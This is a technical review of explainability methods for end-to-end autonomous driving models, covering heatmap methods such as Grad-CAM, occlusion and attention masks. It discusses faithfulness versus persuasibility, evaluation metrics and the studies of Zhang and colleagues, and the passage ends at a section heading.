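# What Makes Deep Driving Models More or Less Explainable

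## What explainability means for a driving model and how it is measured

An end-to-end driving model is a single neural network, trained as one piece, that turns data from a self-driving car's cameras and other sensors into a planned path or into driving actions such as steering, throttle and braking. Explainability is the extent to which people can correctly understand how such a model reaches its outputs. It varies from one model to another, and researchers have no agreed way of measuring it, partly because whether an explanation is true and whether it convinces people are separate questions.

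The older design is modular. Separate programs detect the objects around the car, forecast where they will move, choose a path and control the wheels, and each passes its result to the next. *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems* (Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues, 2021) gives two well-known examples: Stanley, which completed a 142-mile desert race in 2005, and Boss, which won a race through 97 kilometres of urban roads in 2007. When a modular car brakes for no visible reason, an engineer can read the intermediate results and find the stage that failed, such as a detector that mistook a signpost for a pedestrian. The engineer may still not know why the detector made the mistake, since it can itself be a neural network, but there is less to search. However, people choose the intermediate results by hand, and these may not suit the driving task. An early mistake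 also passes to every later stage.

An end-to-end model learns its own intermediate features during training. These are large arrays of numbers without agreed meanings, and the network never has to output a label such as "pedestrian". *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Mirzaie and Rosenhahn, 2025) attributes the difficulty of explaining these models to this lack of intermediate outputs, which makes it hard to find where an error began. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) reports that the car industry generally describes a trade-off in which end-to-end designs perform better and modular ones are easier to explain. It also describes hybrids, in which engineers train several modules jointly with planning as the goal, so an end-to-end model may still have some readable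 parts.

Atakishiyev and colleagues discuss several groups that want explanations. Passengers and backup drivers could intervene if a display showed that the car had misread a speed limit. Developers could use explanations to find faults, and investigators could use them to understand a crash that nobody saw. A passenger needs a short explanation, whereas a court or an insurer needs an exhaustive one after the event. Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) argue in *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* that current methods mainly help researchers and engineers.

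### The parts of a model, in one street scene

Suppose a car with a front camera drives along a city street. A pedestrian steps off the kerb on the right, a van approaches in the opposite lane, and the traffic light ahead is green. An end-to-end model receives the image and outputs "brake" with a probability of 0.90.

The image first passes through the backbone, the part of a vision network that extracts features. Engineers usually start with a backbone already trained on another task, such as classifying photographs. The backbone outputs a stack of small grids called feature maps, each of which records how strongly one learned pattern occurs at each place in the image. Later layers turn these maps into an action. Training adjusts the network to minimise a loss function, which in a simple case measures how far the model's action is from a human driver's. Often the loss is a weighted sum of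 this driving term and others. If it contains only the driving term, two networks that brake equally well for a pedestrian at a crossing can score the same, even if one relies on the shape of a person and the other on the crossing's painted stripes.

A heatmap, also called a saliency map, is an attempt to tell such networks apart. It is an image whose brightness shows how much each region supposedly contributed to the output. If the heatmap for "brake" is bright over the pedestrian and dark elsewhere, a viewer will conclude that the model braked because of the pedestrian.

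One of the two kinds of procedure that produce heatmaps is post-hoc explanation, which researchers compute from a trained model that wasn't designed to provide it. Grad-CAM, a widely used post-hoc method, works on a late layer of the network. It calculates how much the score for "brake" would rise if each value in a feature map rose slightly, then averages these gradients over all positions to get one weight for that map. It multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results together, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the input image. If strengthening a feature map that responds to legs makes braking more likely, that map gets a large weight and the heatmap highlights the pedestrian.

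A built-in explanation comes from a part of the model that the prediction passes through. The usual example is an attention mask, a set of learned weights that strengthen some features and weaken others. In *Toward Explainable End-to-End Driving Models via Simplified Objectification Constraints*, Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues (2024) draw their heatmaps from the features after the mask has been applied. They argue that these heatmaps must be faithful, since the final layers compute the driving action from the same features. This supports their claim but doesn't prove it, because they sum all the channels (the individual feature maps) into one grid, and the layers after the mask can give a bright channel almost no weight. A region can therefore be bright in the heatmap even if it has little effect on the decision.

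### Faithfulness and persuasibility

*Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Yang, Du and Hu, 2019) supplies the definitions that much of the driving literature uses. Faithfulness, which the paper calls fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Persuasibility is how far people understand an explanation and agree with it, whether or not it is faithful. Faithfulness depends only on the explanation and the model, while persuasibility depends on the audience. For safety, an engineer may want a detailed account that a driver in traffic has no time to read.

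Yang and colleagues treat explanations that are part of the model's own structure as fully faithful, and give the example of a model made of readable decision rules. The claim is hard to dispute for such a model, because the rules are the whole computation. It is easier to dispute for an attention mask, which is only one step in a long computation. They hold that no post-hoc explanation of a single decision is fully faithful, and they warn that designers who pursue user satisfaction too eagerly may produce explanations that persuade people but no longer describe the system.

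A persuasive explanation of a car's behavior can be badly wrong, as shown by a track test described in MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. A test car stopped each time it approached a cyclist, so the safety driver reasonably assumed that it had detected the cyclist. The car also carried CW-Net, a module that Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) developed in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. CW-Net expresses a planner's reasoning in concepts such as "close to cyclist" and makes the final stage of the planner use those concepts. Its output showed that the planner had not registered the cyclist and had chosen a path that would have hit them. An emergency braking procedure had stopped the car. The safety driver's explanation was simple and fitted every observation, but anyone relying on it would have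 waited too long to take over.

Zhang and colleagues combine persuasibility with the correctness of the prediction, which gives four cases.

| | Convincing explanation | Unconvincing explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Right prediction** | High explainability: the viewer accepts a sound decision | Low explainability: the viewer doubts a sound decision |
| **Wrong prediction** | Low explainability: the viewer trusts an error | High explainability: the viewer notices the error |

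The lower left cell is the dangerous one. Suppose that in the street scene the model wrongly outputs "accelerate", and its heatmap is bright over the green traffic light. The explanation is clear and gives a lawful reason to drive on, so a backup driver who sees it has less reason to brake than one who has no explanation. Averaging people's satisfaction over all images would count this heatmap as a success, so the ratings for right and wrong predictions need separate averages. Zhang and colleagues divide the wrong-prediction average by the right-prediction average and call the result the deceptive level.

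The table has a weakness too, because it omits faithfulness. The safety driver's theory about the cyclist would fall in the upper left cell because the car was right to stop and the explanation was convincing, even though it was false. A meaningless heatmap would earn credit in the lower right cell for convincing nobody when the model is wrong, although it would convince nobody when the model is right either. *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model...* (Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues, 2026) makes the related argument that high accuracy is not enough to justify trusting a model, and it counts a case as correct only when both the action and the stated reason are right.

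### Comparing a heatmap with the objects in the scene

Human studies are slow, so researchers often compare heatmaps with labelled objects. Zhang and colleagues reason that human attention works on objects, and that people asked why a car braked prefer the answer "that vehicle" to an undefined area. They therefore define the objectification degree, the share of a heatmap's total importance that falls on driving-related objects:

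OD = (sum of L(p) over all pixels p inside the objects) ÷ (sum of L(p) over all pixels)

L(p) is the brightness of the heatmap at pixel p. (A companion measure, the simplification degree, concerns how unevenly the importance is spread among the objects.)

Divide the street scene into 100 equal cells, and let the model's heatmap for "brake" have these values:

| Region | Cells | Importance per cell | Total importance |
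|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Traffic light | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Van | 14 | 1 | 14 |
| Wet patch of road | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Everything else | 75 | 0.2 | 15 |

The pedestrian, the light and the van are the labelled objects. They account for 40 + 6 + 14 = 60 of the 100 units of importance, so the objectification degree is 0.60.

Whether 0.60 is high depends on how much of the image the objects cover. A uniform heatmap gives every one of N pixels the same brightness c, so it carries no information about where the objects are. If the objects cover M pixels, it scores cM ÷ cN = M ÷ N, the share of the image that they cover. In the street scene, objects cover 20 of 100 cells, so a uniform heatmap would score 0.20, and the model's 0.60 is three times as much. On a crowded street where objects filled 55 cells, the uniform heatmap would score 0.55, and 0.60 would be barely better. Scores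 from different datasets or different lists of objects are therefore comparable only when each is set against its own baseline. Zhang and colleagues count lanes as objects alongside vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights, and including lanes raises the baseline because more of the image is covered. A stricter baseline would be a fixed bright blob in the middle of every image. Traffic ahead tends to appear there in driving footage, so the blob may score higher than the uniform heatmap without depending on the model.

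The Shared Interest measures, from Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Interest*, compare two sets of pixels. G is the set that people have marked as relevant, for instance everything inside the objects' bounding boxes. S is the set that the heatmap marks as important. Since most heatmaps contain a continuous range of values, the researcher must first choose a threshold; one option that Boggust and colleagues use is to keep everything more than one standard deviation above the mean. There are three scores, all between 0 and 1:

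- Intersection over union: IoU = |G ∩ S| ÷ |G ∪ S|
- Ground truth coverage: GTC = |G ∩ S| ÷ |G|
- Saliency coverage: SC = |G ∩ S| ÷ |S|

Ground truth coverage is the share of the marked objects that the heatmap highlights, and saliency coverage is the share of the heatmap's important area that lies on marked objects. In the street scene, the mean importance is 1 and the standard deviation is about 2.1, so the threshold is about 3.1. The pedestrian's four cells and the five cells of wet road exceed it. S therefore has nine cells, G has 20, and they share four, which gives an IoU of 4 ÷ 25 = 0.16, a ground truth coverage of 4 ÷ 20 = 0.20 and a saliency coverage of 4 ÷ 9 = 0.44. The traffic light, at 3, is just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 3 would include it and raise the scores to 0.24, 0.30 and 0.55, without any change to the model or the heatmap.

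Chance levels matter for these scores too. Nine cells picked at random would on average have a ground truth coverage of 0.09, a saliency coverage of 0.20 and an IoU of about 0.07. If S were the entire image, ground truth coverage would be 1.00, while the other two scores would equal the objects' share of the image, 0.20. Ground truth coverage can therefore rise just because the heatmap has spread. Dividing ground truth coverage by saliency coverage gives |S| ÷ |G|, the size of the highlighted area relative to the objects. When Mirzaie and Rosenhahn added a term to the loss function of a driving model, average ground truth coverage in one simulated town rose from 0.09 to 0.30, while IoU and saliency coverage both stayed at 0.02. Those figures suggest that the highlighted area became about three times as large, but this estimate is very rough because rounding has a large effect on a value as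 small as 0.02.

A heatmap's agreement with objects is evidence about persuasibility but poor evidence of faithfulness. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) illustrates why with a photograph of a car on a road. If a network recognises the car partly by the road beneath it, a heatmap that marks the road is correct, but a comparison with the car's bounding box penalises it. The wet patch in the street scene raises the same problem. If the model did use the patch, a heatmap that hid it would have a higher objectification degree but be less faithful. Boggust and colleagues therefore read their scores together with the prediction. Low scores on a correctly classified image often mean that the network used the background, as when it recognised an electric locomotive with the help of the tracks. High IoU on a wrongly classified image often points to a hard case, such as a snow-clearing truck labelled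 "snowplow" that the network classified as a pickup.

### Removing and restoring pixels

To learn whether a region mattered to the model, one has to change the region deliberately (an intervention) and see whether the output changes. Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026), in *Output Type Before Quality*, argue for this from safety standards. They derived 19 criteria for evidence from four publications on vehicle safety and machine learning, and judged whether each type of explanation could in principle meet them. One criterion is that an incident investigation must separate a root cause from a symptom. Grad-CAM met two criteria, partly met three and failed 14. The researchers assigned these scores themselves, and they concede that a looser reading of "causal" would give such methods better scores. Their main point holds regardless of the scoring. An investigator who knows that the heatmap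 highlighted the pedestrian still does not know whether the car would have braked on an empty road.

Deletion and insertion curves, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced for image classifiers, test heatmaps by intervention. For deletion, one ranks the pixels from most to least important according to the heatmap, blanks them in that order, and records the probability of the original output as the blanked fraction q goes from 0 to 1. With x(q) for the partly blanked image and f for the probability, the score is the area under the curve:

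Deletion = ∫ f(x(q)) dq, from q = 0 to q = 1

If the heatmap ranks the pixels correctly, the probability drops sharply early on and the area is small. Insertion instead starts from an empty or blurred picture and restores the most important pixels first, so a large area is good.

In the street scene, suppose that blanking the pedestrian's four cells lowers the probability of "brake" from 0.90 to 0.30. Blanking the wet patch as well lowers it to 0.20, and it settles at 0.10 once the light and the van are blanked too. The area under the straight lines joining these points is 0.14. Suppose a second model has the same heatmap, but its braking depends on the van. Its probability stays at 0.90 after the pedestrian, the patch and the light are blanked, and drops to 0.10 only as the van is blanked, which gives an area of 0.24. Both heatmaps have an objectification degree of 0.60 and the same Shared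 Interest scores, and a viewer would find them equally convincing. Of these measures, only the deletion curve shows that the first model's heatmap is more faithful than the second's.

Most of the curves' faults come from the odd images used to compute them. A patch of pixels on a plain background can look like an unrelated object; Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval patch that a classifier takes for a balloon. To reduce this effect, they start insertion from a blurred image. They found that blurring didn't work for deletion, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings, so they used a constant colour instead. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharply concentrated heatmaps score better on deletion and spread-out ones on insertion. The same paper treats deletion as the better measure because it starts with the real photograph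 and its early steps stay close to it, whereas the paper's version of insertion starts with a black image.

Deletion areas are hard to compare between two driving models, because a model that starts at a probability of 0.50 will tend to have a smaller area than one that starts at 0.90, regardless of how good its heatmap is. The natural baseline is the curve that the same model produces when the researcher removes pixels in random order. A model that outputs a steering angle has no class probability to track, so the researcher must record the change in the angle instead.

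### Asking people

Persuasibility depends on how people respond to an explanation, so measuring it ultimately requires human participants. Zhang and colleagues recruited five people with driving licences, and at least three of them judged each explanation without knowing what the model had predicted. In one test, participants rated heatmaps from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw only the part of the image that the heatmap marked as most important and had to say which of three actions (accelerating, steering left and steering right) were available. The researchers used macro F1 to measure how well these answers agreed with the ones people gave for the whole image. F1 combines precision (the share of "available" answers that are right) with recall (the share of available actions that the participant finds), and macro F1 is the average F1 over the three actions.

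The second test is more informative because participants have to use the explanation, but it too needs a baseline. Of the 500 scenes in the dataset, accelerating is possible in 450, steering left in 175 and steering right in 205. Someone who marked every action as possible without looking at the images would get F1 scores of 0.95, 0.52 and 0.58, and a macro F1 of 0.68. The 1-to-5 ratings have no chance level, and with so few raters, a small difference between two models may reflect one person's taste. Neither test measures faithfulness, because a heatmap that always marked the nearest vehicles and the traffic lights would often let participants work out the right action, whatever the model had used.

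### Where the four factors come from

The question of what makes one driving model more explainable than another comes from a 2024 paper by Zhang and colleagues. They concluded that factors besides prediction accuracy influence explainability, and named four whose impact remained to be explored: the type of task, the structure of the model, the loss function and the choice of explanation method. Their results suggested to them that the task matters. They saw no solid evidence that simpler explanations reduce accuracy, but suspected that this was because a few objects are usually enough to decide which of the three actions are available. They expected that a trade-off might appear in tasks where every object in the scene matters.

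Their experiments also vary the model and the explanation method at the same time. The heatmaps for their plain model, which has no attention mask, come from Grad-CAM, while those for the models with a mask come from the mask. A difference between the heatmaps may therefore come from the model, the explanation method, or both.

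## Explaining one driving model by pixels or by objects

Different explanation methods can produce different heatmaps for the same trained driving model, and people may trust some of them far more than others. Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues studied this in *More Persuasive Explanation Method for End-to-End Driving Models* (2023) by explaining the same three networks in two ways. A pixel-level explanation assigns an importance to every pixel, so it can highlight sky, buildings or bare asphalt. An object-level explanation assigns importance only to labelled things such as vehicles, lanes, pedestrians and traffic lights.

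### The BDD-3AA dataset

The networks learned from BDD-3AA ("3 available actions"), which the researchers built from BDD-100K, a large collection of driving videos. Most driving datasets record what the driver did. If one driver changes lane and another stays in lane in nearly the same situation, a model trained on those records gets conflicting answers that nothing in the scene can explain. BDD-3AA instead labels whether accelerating, steering left and steering right are each available, and several can be available at once. For example, a solid double line on the left makes steering left unavailable, whatever the driver wanted to do.

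The dataset has 500 clips of two consecutive frames, all from city streets and residential areas. The researchers hand-picked scenes in which the camera sat in the centre of the car and pointed straight ahead. They trained on 300 clips, validated on 100 and tested on the other 100, repeating this five times with different splits.

A person or model that always answers "available" gets a macro F1 of about 0.68, so the useful range on this dataset starts there. (This answer gets an F1 of 2p ÷ (1 + p) on an action that is available in a share p of the clips.) For accelerating alone, the range starts at 0.95, and a test set of 100 clips contains only about ten scenes in which accelerating is unavailable. A model that always allows accelerating and never allows steering has a higher plain accuracy than one that allows everything, with 71% of the individual labels right compared with 55%, but its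 macro F1 is only 0.32 because it scores zero on both steering actions.

Two of the three networks, LRCN-18 and LRCN-50, pass each frame through a ResNet backbone (18 or 50 layers) pretrained on photographs, then through an LSTM, a network that processes the frames in order. The third, 3D-CNN, has a backbone pretrained on video, with filters that span time as well as height and width.

### Covering one object at a time

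To find out how much a van matters, the researchers run the original image x through the model f and record the prediction. They then fill the van's bounding box with grey pixels, run the altered image and record the new prediction. The importance of object Oᵢ is the size of the change:

g(Oᵢ) = |f(x) − f(x with Oᵢ covered)|

If covering the pedestrian lowers the probability of "brake" from 0.90 to 0.30, the pedestrian's importance is 0.60. If covering the van lowers it to 0.85, the van's importance is 0.05. After repeating this for every labelled object, the researchers colour each box by its importance. The procedure is a form of occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced in 2014 by moving a grey patch around a photograph. It needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any network that takes images. However, a wet patch of road has no bounding box, so it cannot appear in the heatmap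 however much the model relies on it.

Eight people with driving licences compared these heatmaps with ones from Grad-CAM in two tests, which the researchers used again in 2024. The participants judged actions from partial images and rated heatmaps from 1 to 5. To make the partial images, the researchers divided each picture into an 8 × 8 grid and greyed out everything except the most important cell, then showed the top two, three and four cells. A cell's score was the sum of its pixels' importance for Grad-CAM, and the score of the most important object centred in the cell for the object method. The object-level explanations did better on both tests for all three networks.

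Zhang and colleagues saw a possible flaw in this result. Covering a larger box tends to change the prediction more, whatever is inside it. Nearby objects look large and are usually the ones that matter to a driver, so the heatmaps could look sensible partly because they reflect size.

Their second approach avoids the patch by training a logistic regression, a random forest and a small neural network on descriptions of the objects instead of on images. Each description is a list of 168 zeros and ones. Pedestrians take up 24 entries, one for each combination of two sizes, three positions and four directions of motion, and an entry is 1 if at least one such pedestrian is present. The five kinds of obstacle, including pedestrians, take up 120 entries, two kinds of traffic light take up 12, and four kinds of lane take up 36. The researchers explained these models with LIME, a post-hoc method that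 fits a simpler model to imitate the original model's behaviour around one input and uses the simpler model's weights as the explanation.

On average, participants found these explanations slightly more persuasive than the grey-patch ones, even though the object-based models predicted less accurately than the image networks. Zhang and colleagues saw this as a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The evidence for that is thin, because the input, the model and the explanation method all changed together, and a model that receives only objects can only be explained in terms of objects. The result makes it less likely that box size alone explains why people preferred objects.

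### A test of faithfulness

A network that computes with pixels may not follow object boundaries, so an explanation in terms of objects could please people and still misdescribe the network. The same group took up this objection to its own work in a follow-up, *Comprehensive Evaluation of End-to-End Driving Model Explanations for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues, 2024), which compares the object method with three pixel-level methods on the same three networks: Grad-CAM, the plain gradient and integrated gradients. The plain gradient, which the paper calls "saliency", is how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Integrated gradients adds up such gradients while the image changes step by step from a blank baseline to the real picture.

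The faithfulness test is a deletion curve adjusted so that objects and pixels are compared with the same share of the image covered. If the three most important objects fill 23% of an image, the researchers compare covering them with covering the top 23% of pixels in a pixel-level heatmap. They measure the macro F1 between the model's predictions before and after covering, and take the area under the curve as the covered share rises from 1% to 60%, the most that the labelled objects ever fill. If covering had no effect, the area would be about 59. Five people with driving licences repeated the two human tests, and at least three of them judged each case.

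| Explanation method | Area under the curve (lower is better) | Macro F1 from partial images, % | Rating, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object-level | 30.94 / 40.01 / 33.41 | 74.55 / 75.14 / 75.74 | 4.20 / 3.52 / 3.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 41.10 / 47.30 / 38.64 | 73.68 / 71.89 / 73.93 | 3.25 / 2.91 / 3.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.01 / 42.18 / 38.97 | 73.07 / 72.90 / 72.45 | 3.31 / 2.74 / 3.17 |
| Plain gradient | 44.27 / 46.37 / 39.37 | 72.60 / 73.45 / 73.00 | 3.43 / 2.99 / 3.24 |

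*Each cell gives LRCN-18 / LRCN-50 / 3D-CNN.*

The object method wins every comparison, though by very different amounts. Its ratings are 0.53 to 0.77 points above those of the best pixel-level method, which is a clear gap even for so few raters. With partial images its lead is only 0.9 to 1.8 percentage points, and all twelve scores lie between 71 and 76, not far above the 68 that a participant could expect from always answering "available". (That comparison is approximate, since the reference here is what participants said about the whole image and not the dataset's labels.)

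Among the three pixel-level methods, people rated the plain gradient highest for every network, but it was the least faithful for two of them. Integrated gradients was the most faithful of the three for LRCN-18 and LRCN-50, but people rated it lowest for LRCN-50 and 3D-CNN.

The faithfulness result has a more basic problem, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The object method ranks objects by covering them and measuring how the prediction changes, and the test then covers them in that order and measures the same thing. This gives the object method an advantage over one built on gradients. They conclude that occlusion is naturally faithful, but a more cautious conclusion is that it predicts well how the model responds when objects are covered in grey.

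The comparison also changes both the form of the explanation, from pixels to objects, and the method used to compute it, from Grad-CAM to occlusion. One could separate the two by adding up Grad-CAM's values inside each bounding box, for an object-level Grad-CAM, or by moving a small grey patch over the whole image, for pixel-level occlusion. The follow-up tries neither, and it rules out the small patch because these models take consecutive frames and an object's position in both frames is much easier to obtain than a pixel's.

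Other researchers have also moved away from plain pixel heatmaps for driving. In *Traffic Scene-Informed Attribution of Autonomous Driving Decisions*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2021) argue that methods designed for image classifiers often work less well on driving models, and they base their explanations on a common representation of traffic scenes. In *Understanding Decision-Making of Autonomous Driving via Semantic Attribution*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that numbers attached to pixels are hard to understand, and they add information about what the important features mean. Zhang's group later built the preference for objects into training.

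### What the grey patch adds to the image

No car in the training data had a flat grey rectangle hanging in front of it. Covering an object therefore does two things at once, and the formula for importance mixes them. Let x₀ be the same scene with the object gone and the real background in its place. Then:

f(x) − f(x with patch) = [f(x) − f(x₀)] + [f(x₀) − f(x with patch)]

The first bracket is the effect of the object, which the explanation is supposed to show. The second is the effect of putting a grey rectangle into an otherwise normal scene. Suppose a van blocks the lane, the score for "accelerate" is 0.30, and without the van it would be 0.80. If the network treats the rectangle as another obstacle and outputs 0.35, the van's importance comes out as 0.05 instead of 0.50. The method can also overstate importance. A parked car that makes no difference to the score might get an importance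 of 0.40 because the patch over it looks like something in the road.

The second bracket probably grows with the size of the patch, which would contribute to the size effect that Zhang and colleagues noticed. This is a particular concern for lanes, because a lane line running diagonally towards the horizon is thin, but its bounding box can cover a large part of the road, including other vehicles.

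Medical imaging shows more clearly how much the choice of what replaces a deleted region can distort a test. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) ran deletion tests on a vision transformer (a network that splits an image into patches and lets them exchange information) that classifies breast MRI scans. When they blacked out regions with a value outside the normal range, the area under the curve was 0.347 for Grad-CAM and 0.355 for a random ranking, so the test barely separated the two. When they instead removed the same patches from the transformer's internal computation without replacing them, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the random ranking 0.512. Another method, HiResCAM, went from slightly worse than random to clearly better. The study covers one model with an accuracy of only 57%, and grey is a milder replacement than an out-of-range black, so the numbers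 don't carry over to driving.

Zhang's convolutional networks have no separate patches to drop in this way. A researcher could instead fill the box with plausible road, or cover an equally large area without an object and see how much the prediction changes. The 2024 test also lacks a random-order baseline. Researchers need to take the same care when they remove objects from scenes given to driving models that write out their reasoning.

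### Why heatmaps of the same model disagree

Grad-CAM, occlusion and attention masks measure different quantities, so they can disagree even when all three are applied correctly. Grad-CAM estimates how the output would change if the network's late features became slightly stronger. Occlusion measures how the output changes when a whole region is removed. An attention mask shows how strongly the network weights each location before the remaining layers process it.

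Suppose the light in the street scene is red, the pedestrian and the light each add 0.9 to the score for "brake", and the network caps the score at 1. Covering the pedestrian leaves 0.9 from the light, so occlusion gives the pedestrian an importance of 0.1. The light gets 0.1 for the same reason, even though the two together account for the entire score. A viewer would conclude from this heatmap that neither matters much. Grad-CAM's heatmap is blank, because slightly strengthening a feature doesn't change the score once it has reached the cap, so a viewer would learn nothing from it. An attention mask that splits its weight equally between them produces two bright spots, and a viewer would conclude that both matter equally.

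The two methods also disagree because Grad-CAM discards negative contributions, whereas the object method takes the absolute value of the change in score. This matters for BDD-3AA, where an object is often the reason an action is unavailable. A car in the left lane lowers the score for "steering left is available", so the object method highlights the car, while Grad-CAM applied to that score leaves it dark and highlights whatever raised the score. Most drivers would prefer the object method's heatmap, and this difference, rather than the use of objects, could explain some of the gap in the human ratings.

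*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 explanation methods on eight image networks and found that rankings from convolutional networks don't reliably hold for transformers. Grad-CAM and a closely related method scored best at placing importance inside objects' bounding boxes on convolutional networks and most transformers. Measuring against the objects' exact outlines showed that most of this advantage was an artefact of using boxes. Attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of successive layers, gave stable heatmaps that located objects poorly.

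### Heatmaps of networks with random weights

A heatmap can look sensible even when it has almost nothing to do with what the model learned. To test for this, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, took trained image classifiers and replaced their weights with random numbers one layer at a time, from the top down, until no learned weights remained. They recomputed the heatmap after each step. If a heatmap explains the trained model, it should change substantially as the learned weights are replaced.

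The heatmaps from the plain gradient and from Grad-CAM changed. Those from guided backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient that discards negative gradients at each layer on the way back to the image, stayed almost the same. So did those from guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM heatmaps together. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had lost their trained weights, although the signs of the values were unrelated to the original ones. The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels, so they could only memorise their training images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant.

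Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing methods to an edge detector, which produces similar pictures without a model or training. This is a concern for driving research because vehicles, kerbs and lane lines have strong edges. A heatmap that only traced edges could therefore have a fairly high objectification degree, even if it came from an untrained network.

Later work still uses the test but treats it as less conclusive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome depends on the task. In its tasks, each image contains several items but only one determines the label, and guided backpropagation passes the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports part of the original finding, because every method it tried that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to random weights.

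Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the randomisation test to rank methods. A method usually scores better the less similar its heatmaps are before and after randomisation, so pure noise gets an excellent score. The test also randomises the upper layers first, leaving much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of sky, the upper layers can't respond to it either, so a faithful heatmap must stay dark there both before and after. Guided backpropagation does badly on the randomisation test, but it clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients when Binder and colleagues covered regions of the image and measured the effect.

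Recent papers reflect these objections. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the check as a complementary diagnostic, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls it necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass and still be uninformative.

*Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps* (2023) applies the check to a detector that finds objects around a vehicle. When all weights were random, the heatmaps became meaningless, so the method passed. When the backbone was pretrained and only the transformer after it had random weights, the heatmaps were very noisy but still had some highlights on relevant objects. The paper reasonably treats the noise as evidence that the heatmaps depend on the transformer. The remaining highlights fit the argument about φ and g, because a pretrained backbone responds to cars before any later layer has been trained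 to use that response. A highlighted car is therefore weak evidence that the layers that choose the driving action use it.

### The dispute over attention weights

Language-model researchers had debated whether attention is a faithful explanation well before Zhang's group claimed that attention masks are faithful. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied networks that read a text, give each word an attention weight and classify the text from the weighted sum. They reasoned that if the weights explain the prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

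Attention did not consistently agree with gradients about which words mattered. On film reviews, the rank correlation between the two averaged 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The researchers could also often find very different attention weights that left the prediction nearly unchanged. In one negative review, the network's attention fell mainly on "waste". When the researchers moved it to other words, mostly "was", the output stayed at 0.01.

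Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but not the conclusion drawn from the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, after training, without showing that any trained network would produce them. Finding other weights also doesn't make the original ones wrong, since attention may be *an* explanation without being the only one.

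They proposed tests of their own, one of which fixes all weights at the same value and retrains the network. On a set of news articles, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention contributed almost nothing there and there was nothing for its weights to explain. On hospital records of diabetes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. In another test, they gave the learned weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. For diabetes, its F1 was 0.753 with the learned weights, 0.404 with equal weights and 0.503 with weights from a network trained to attend differently. That supports the view that learned weights carry information, though on records of anaemia the deliberately different weights did as well as the learned ones (0.932 against 0.931).

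The disagreement has since narrowed but not ended. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) looked only at tasks where attention agrees with other measures of importance, and concluded from experiments with people that it still failed to support trust and reliance. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) defends using attention weights as part of an explanation when the aim is faithfulness to the model's architecture. *There is More to Attention* (2025) still starts from attention to explain vision transformers, but filters it statistically before presenting it.

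A result from Jain and Wallace suggests that the brightest region of an attention heatmap is least likely to have determined the output when the network mixes information between locations before applying attention. Attention agreed much better with gradients in networks that process each word separately (0.65 on the film reviews) than in networks that first mix each word with its neighbours. The late layers of a convolutional backbone also mix information from a wide area, so a weight on one location may reflect what is visible somewhere else.

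Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, had dealt with this in a steering network before the dispute began. They treated the areas the network attended to as only possible influences on its steering. For example, it attended to trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand, presumably because it had to check those places for signs. They grouped the attended areas into blobs, set the pixels of each blob to zero in turn, and kept only the blobs whose removal changed the steering prediction. The remaining heatmap was simpler and closer to what the network used. However, blacking out a blob, like covering a van in grey, produces an image unlike those in the training data.

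## Loss terms that reward object-centred, simple heatmaps

If people prefer explanations in terms of objects, researchers can try to train a network whose heatmaps fall on objects. Many earlier attempts built an object detector into the driving model, which limits the choice of architecture. In 2023, Zhang's group instead attached a small network, the Refined Objectification Branch (ROB), to an ordinary driving model. ROB's heatmaps could fall largely on objects, but they often highlighted too many. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues published its successor, Simplified Objectification Branches (SOB), which adds a loss term that favours heatmaps that mark a few objects as important and many as unimportant.

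The group wanted simple heatmaps partly for safety. Suppose a model makes a wrong prediction because of a distant vehicle on the right. Its heatmap highlights that vehicle, but also a dozen other things, including a nearby car on the left that any driver would watch. A viewer sees the nearby car highlighted, concludes that the model has understood the scene, and misses the cause of the error.

### The two branches

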